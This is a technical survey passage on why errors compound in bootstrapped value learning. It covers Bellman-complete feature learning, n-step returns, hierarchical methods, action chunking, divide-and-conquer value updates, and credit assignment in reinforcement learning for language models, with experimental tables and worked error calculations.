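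Other researchers analysed when the updates of deep networks become unstable. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) used a linear approximation to determine when an update is a contraction in the maximum norm. They also designed an algorithm that trained stably on simulated robots without target networks. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) attributes offline divergence to self-excitation, in which raising an estimate also raises its own target. The paper uses an eigenvalue measure to predict divergence and proposes layer normalisation to prevent it. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network and limits how it extrapolates, but unlike BCQ, it does not restrict the policy. The analysis does not cover online learning or the effect of gradually updated target networks.

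### Learning features that do not amplify errors

If pre-trained features amplify errors because they violate completeness, training them for completeness should help. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, tested this on four control tasks in which the agent sees only images. Their method, BCRL, looks for features φ, a matrix M and a vector ρ such that

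Mφ(s, a) = γ E[φ(s′, π(s′))] and ρ·φ(s, a) = r(s, a).

If both equations hold, a backup of any linear function is linear. With unlimited data and no penalty, the matrix γL is then the transpose of M. If M cannot lengthen any vector, repeated rounds cannot enlarge an error in the weights. BCRL also rewards features that vary in every direction, because trivial features, such as all zeros, would otherwise satisfy the first equation.

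The data were 100,000 samples from a policy that performed about a quarter as well as the target. For comparison, Chang and colleagues trained features with CURL and SPR, two methods adapted from image recognition. On some tasks, the error with these features grew exponentially with the number of rounds, while BCRL remained stable. This is independent evidence for the 2021 finding, from different tasks and features.

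To separate the effects of completeness and coverage, Chang and colleagues added 100,000 samples from the target policy, enough to make up half the data. Errors still grew with CURL and SPR features, so poor coverage alone could not explain the failures. Both properties mattered for BCRL, which became less accurate on one task without its coverage term and on another without its completeness term. Its overall accuracy was similar to that of fitted Q-evaluation, which trains the whole network on bootstrapped targets. The specialised features therefore brought stability but no clear gain in accuracy from the usual starting states.

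In *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2024) found BCRL sensitive to its settings and proposed KROPE instead. KROPE gives two state-action pairs similar features if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar pairs under the target policy. They proved that features with exactly this property are Bellman complete and keep repeated least-squares fits stable. In experiments against seven other methods, KROPE improved stability and accuracy on 10 of 13 datasets. Learning the features could still be unstable because it involves bootstrapping, with the similarity of two pairs depending on the estimated similarity of the pairs that follow.

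## Experiments on shortening the horizon since 2025

BCRL and KROPE train features so that a backup does not enlarge errors. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to reduce the number of backups. In the error recursion, fewer backups mean fewer multiplications by the amplification factor c and fewer new errors ε.

### More data without better results

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether offline methods can solve long tasks if they get enough data. They collected up to one billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, 1,000 times as many as in a typical offline dataset. In one task, a robot arm must move eight cubes to given positions. In two others, it must solve a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the last, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. Scripts without access to the test goals collected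 the data by performing random movements, such as placing a random cube in a random position. The recorded runs lasted 1,000 steps, or 4,000 in the maze, and γ was 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps.

To remove other difficulties, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of images and excluded test goals that seemed to require unusual generalisation. On versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data, which suggests that the data-collection scripts cover the possible situations well enough.

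They tested four standard methods. Flow BC is behaviour cloning with a network that can represent several actions for the same state. IQL bootstraps, but only from actions in the data. SAC+BC bootstraps from its own policy's actions and penalises that policy for departing from the data. CRL learns from the recorded runs how likely each state is to lead to each goal, without bootstrapping. Their success rates on the 20-button puzzle were as follows.

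| Method | 1 million transitions | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| IQL | 8% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| CRL | 0% | 0% | 15% | 19% |
| SAC+BC | 17% | 19% | 19% | 16% |

The 20% ceiling arose because, with a billion transitions, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC usually solved one of the five test goals and never the other four. On the cube task, all four methods scored zero at every dataset size.

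Park and colleagues then tried nine kinds of changes to training, mostly with SAC+BC. These included networks up to 35 times larger, transformers, ten Q-networks instead of two, and training for five times as long. Some helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the four tasks as shortening the horizon.

### Isolating the number of backups

To test whether repeated backups were the cause, Park and colleagues used a variant of the combination lock with two actions per state. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained deep Q-networks on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. One version bootstrapped after every step, and the other after 64 recorded steps. With 4,096 states, the 64-step version reduces the number of backups from 4,096 to 64.

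The one-step network's success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Both networks matched their own bootstrapped targets about equally well, but the one-step network had much larger errors relative to the true values, and these errors grew with distance from the goal. Changing the network size, the learning rate or the speed of the target network helped little or not at all.

The error recursion explains how similarly accurate fits can produce such different value errors. Suppose every fit misses its target by 0.01 in the same direction, and the correct action still looks best in every state. With c = 1, the error at the start of the longest lock is about 41 with one-step backups and 0.64 with 64-step backups.

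The experiment is good evidence that errors accumulate in deep Q-learning, but it does not show that they multiply, because errors would grow with distance from the goal whether they add (c = 1) or multiply (c > 1). The one-step data also covered every state and action equally, so the experiment does not test the effect of missing coverage, which causes the worst amplification in Wang, Foster and Kakade's instance.

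Slow learning could also lower the reported success rates, which are averages over the whole of training, but it probably doesn't explain the value errors, which were measured at the end. One-step backups carry information back only one state at a time. The target network moved 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update, so a change takes roughly 200 updates to pass through it. At that rate, information would cross 4,096 states in about 820,000 updates, and the experiment ran for 5 million.

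The two datasets also differ in a way that favours the 64-step network. In the one-step data, a wrong action in the first state adds only one step, so the network must detect a difference of 1 between values near −4,095. In the 64-step data, every wrong action begins a series of 64 wrong actions, which widens the difference to 64. This makes it easier to choose correctly near the start, but it does not directly explain the larger errors in the one-step network's values.

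### What n-step returns gain and lose

The 64-step version uses an n-step return, which adds up n recorded rewards before it bootstraps:

y = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n Q(s_{t+n}, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in the state n steps later. A plan of H steps then needs about H/n backups. The table shows the effect for H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, assuming that c and ε do not depend on n.

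| n | Backups | Error bound at c = 1 | Error bound at c = 1.01 | Steps that follow recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1.7 | 900 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 980 |

With n = 50, an amplification factor of 1.01 does almost no harm, but the last column shows another error. Only the first action in each group of 50 is being evaluated, and the behaviour policy chose the other 49. If each of these recorded actions earns 0.01 less than the learned policy's action would, the estimate for the whole plan is 9.8 too low, which is almost as large as the error of 10 that one-step backups accumulate at c = 1. The method therefore works best when the recorded runs are nearly optimal over short stretches, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

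Longer returns are also noisier. If the rewards have independent noise, the sum of 50 rewards has about seven times the standard deviation of a single reward, so averaging the noise down to the same level takes 50 times as many samples.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state problem has no choice of action and no rewards, so it shows the benefit of n-step returns without the bias. With equal data from both states, an n-step return changes the amplification factor from 6γ/5 to 6γ^n/5. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.188 for n = 1 and 1.085 for n = 10, and it first falls below one at n = 19.

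On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues added n-step returns to SAC+BC, with n = 50 for the cubes and the maze and n = 25 for the puzzles. They kept the same network size and, apart from the longer return, the same training objective, but tuned the penalty for departing from the data separately. On the 20-button puzzle, the success rate rose from 0% with a million transitions to 40% with ten million and 71% with 100 million, and stayed at 71% with a billion. With a million transitions, ordinary SAC+BC did better, at 17%.

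### Shortening the policy's task as well

A distant goal also makes the policy harder to learn. Even with a perfect value function, a network must represent the best action for every combination of state and goal, and in a maze this can depend on the entire layout. In a hierarchical policy, an upper policy chooses a subgoal about n steps away, and a lower policy chooses the actions to reach it. For a horizon of H = 1,000 steps and n = 50, the upper policy chooses 20 subgoals in a row, and the lower policy plans at most about 50 steps ahead.

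Park and colleagues designed a method of this kind, SHARSA. Its upper policy samples 32 subgoals from a model trained to imitate the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Learning those values takes about 20 backups for a 1,000-step plan. The lower policy imitates the recorded actions. A variant, double SHARSA, also learns values for the lower policy and uses them to choose among 32 candidate actions. Learning these additional values takes up to about 50 more backups within each subgoal.

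Two other methods shorten only the policy's horizon. Hierarchical flow BC trains both levels of its policy to imitate the data and uses no value function. HIQL derives a hierarchical policy from a value function learned with one-step backups. The table gives success rates after training on one billion transitions, or 100 million for the maze.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Giant maze |
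|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | Nothing | 0% | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| CRL | Nothing, but does not bootstrap | 0% | 19% | 12% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | Nothing | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| n-step SAC+BC | Value learning | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Hierarchical flow BC | Policy | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL | Policy | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | Both | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
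| Double SHARSA | Both | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

The comparison between SAC+BC and its n-step version is the clearest evidence that fewer backups help. The n-step version does much better on three tasks, but the cube task remains unsolved. On the cube task, hierarchical imitation raises the success rate from 0% to 27% without estimating any values, so accumulated value error cannot be the reason ordinary imitation fails. CRL avoids bootstrapping altogether and still does poorly on everything except the maze, which suggests that accumulated value error does not explain its failures either.

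SHARSA's success on the puzzles is harder to attribute because it does more than reduce the number of backups. It also learns the values of the recorded behaviour from that behaviour's own data, which largely removes the distribution shift between the states in the data and the states used in the targets. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's analysis of linear methods, removing this shift keeps c at or below γ, so SHARSA may benefit from a smaller c as well as fewer backups.

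None of the methods solved all four tasks, and more data did not always help. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

### Action chunking

In an n-step return, Q depends on one action but the recorded rewards depend on n of them. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, remove this mismatch by making Q depend on all n actions. Their method, Q-chunking, estimates the value of a whole sequence, called a chunk, and updates it with the rewards that the same chunk earned:

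Q(s_t, a_t, …, a_{t+n−1}) ← r_t + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n Q(s_{t+n}, next chunk).

The policy also chooses a whole chunk of actions and carries it out without reacting to what happens meanwhile. For H = 1,000, chunks of 50 actions would require 20 backups, while the chunks of five that Li and colleagues mostly used would require 200.

They describe the chunked target as unbiased. This is true if the environment is deterministic, but chance events within a chunk can reintroduce bias. Suppose a light turns red or green at random after the first action, and the recorded agent always presses the matching button and earns 1. Every recorded chunk then earned 1, but a policy that commits to a button before seeing the light earns only 0.5 on average.

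Li and colleagues trained each method offline and then online. They tested several algorithms, including best-of-N and FQL, with and without chunking. Best-of-N, which they introduced as a baseline, samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value. FQL, an existing method, trains a network to choose high-value actions close to those in the data. The average success rates over 25 robot-arm tasks were as follows.

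| Algorithm | Target | After offline training | After online practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | One-step | 51% | 63% |
| Best-of-N | n-step | 25% | 50% |
| Best-of-N | Chunked | 52% | 86% |
| FQL | One-step | 37% | 58% |
| FQL | n-step | 27% | 57% |
| FQL | Chunked | 38% | 86% |

Chunking adds only one percentage point in offline training. Nearly all the gain appears online, where chunking can also affect which data the agent collects. Li and colleagues list better exploration as one of the method's two main benefits. Early in online training on one of the three-cube tasks, the chunked policy paused less often and moved the robot's hand through a wider range of positions. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the improvement comes from fewer backups. The small offline gain is not strong evidence against a benefit from fewer backups, because success rates on many of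 the tasks were already close to 0% or 100%.

The n-step versions did worse on average than the one-step versions, the opposite of what Park and colleagues found with large datasets. Dataset size may be part of the reason, since n-step returns also failed to help SAC+BC with only a million transitions. However, results were mixed on Li and colleagues' four-cube tasks, which used 100 million transitions. After online practice, n-step returns raised FQL's success rate from 3% to 36% but lowered best-of-N's from 12% to 0%.

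Longer chunks reduce the number of backups, but a policy with very long chunks reacts too rarely or has to predict too many actions at once. On the three-cube tasks, Li and colleagues tried chunk lengths of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. Final performance improved up to a length of 10 and then declined, and policies with chunks of 50 never succeeded.

### Divide and conquer

With n-step returns or fixed-length chunks, a plan ten times as long still needs ten times as many backups. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) tried to make this number grow only logarithmically by joining estimates for two short segments into an estimate for a longer one. The method applies to tasks where the agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and it assumes a deterministic environment.

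Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. Travelling through an intermediate state w can never be shorter than the best route, so

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

and the two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest path. The value of reaching the goal is γ^d, so adding distances corresponds to multiplying values. This gives the update

V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g).

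If w is always halfway, two one-step segments form a two-step segment, two of those form a four-step segment, and ten rounds of doubling are enough for 1,024 steps.

The benefit of doubling depends on the kind of error. Suppose every fit makes the estimated distance 1% too long. After 1,000 one-step backups, a true distance of 1,000 is estimated at about 2.1 million. After ten rounds of doubling, the estimate is only about 10% too long. With 20 backups of 50 steps each, it would be about 11% too long. At this horizon, doubling therefore has little advantage over n-step backups with a well-chosen n.

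Doubling takes a logarithmic number of rounds, which limits how often errors multiply but not how many new errors can be added. If every fit instead adds a fixed error of 0.01 steps, doubling does not help in the worst case. Joining 1,000 single steps into one route takes 999 combinations in any order, and each sum includes the errors of both halves, so the total error is about 10 steps, the same as with one-step backups.

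The maximum over w favours any intermediate state whose value is overestimated. To limit this, Transitive RL considers only states that the recorded run visited between s and g. It also replaces the exact maximum with a regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and gives shorter segments more weight because the longer ones depend on them. Park and colleagues report that earlier versions of the update failed completely on most of their simulated robot tasks. On tasks that take more than 1,000 steps, Transitive RL often outperformed both one-step bootstrapping and methods based on complete returns.

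Transitive RL splits each segment at a random point, so it can take more rounds than the ideal, and it may update a long segment before its parts are accurate. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) replaces the random split with a fixed order. Its algorithm, DCRL, repeatedly cuts a recorded segment in half until only single steps remain. It sets the value of each single step to γ and trains the value of each longer segment after the values of its two halves. A 1,000-step segment has 1,999 pieces, but they form only about ten levels above the single steps.

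### Language models and long reasoning

Training language models with reinforcement learning on long reasoning involves the same choice between bootstrapping and complete returns. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Often the only reward comes at the end, when a checker scores the final answer. In that case, a 1,000-token response is a 1,000-step plan with a single reward.

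Some training methods score only whole responses. Group relative policy optimization, for example, samples several responses to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes every token in the better responses more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. Every target is an observed score, so training doesn't build on earlier value estimates, whose errors could grow.

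The drawback is that the updates have high variance. Suppose a single token out of 1,000 determines whether the answer is correct. The method gives the other 999 tokens the same credit or blame. Their contributions cancel out on average, but if all tokens affect the model's weights about equally, the variance of an update is roughly 1,000 times as large as if only the decisive token received credit, and averaging out the noise takes roughly 1,000 times as many responses.

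An accurate value function would solve this credit assignment problem by estimating the chance of success after every token, since the estimate would change only at the decisive token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy, usually trains a value function for this purpose. It combines the function's estimates with observed rewards using a parameter λ, much like the one in Sarsa.

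Without discounting, the final score has a direct weight of λ^k in the target for a token k positions earlier. At λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.6% for k = 100 and about 5 × 10^−23 for k = 1,000, so the training signal for the early tokens of a long response comes almost entirely from value estimates. A λ of 0.95 corresponds to an average return length of 20 steps, so information about the score takes about 50 backups to travel 1,000 tokens and 500 to travel 10,000. At λ = 1, the weight is always 1 and the targets contain no bootstrapped value, but they again have the noise of complete returns.

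*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's collapse on long chains of thought to the way PPO optimises the value function. This kind of failure need not involve geometric amplification. PPO learns from responses that the current model or a very recent version of it has just produced, so there is little distribution shift to push c above one. Value estimates can also be poor simply because it is hard to tell from an unfinished argument whether it will succeed.

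Language models let researchers distinguish these causes unusually directly, because training can restart from any partial response. Averaging the scores of 100 continuations sampled from the same point estimates the chance of success there, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If the value function's errors are small near the end of a response and grow steadily towards the beginning, compounding is the likely cause. If they are already large near the end, the value function probably evaluates the text itself poorly. If almost every continuation fails, the main problem is exploration. A model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of 16 responses, which leaves little to learn from, whether training uses complete returns or value estimates.
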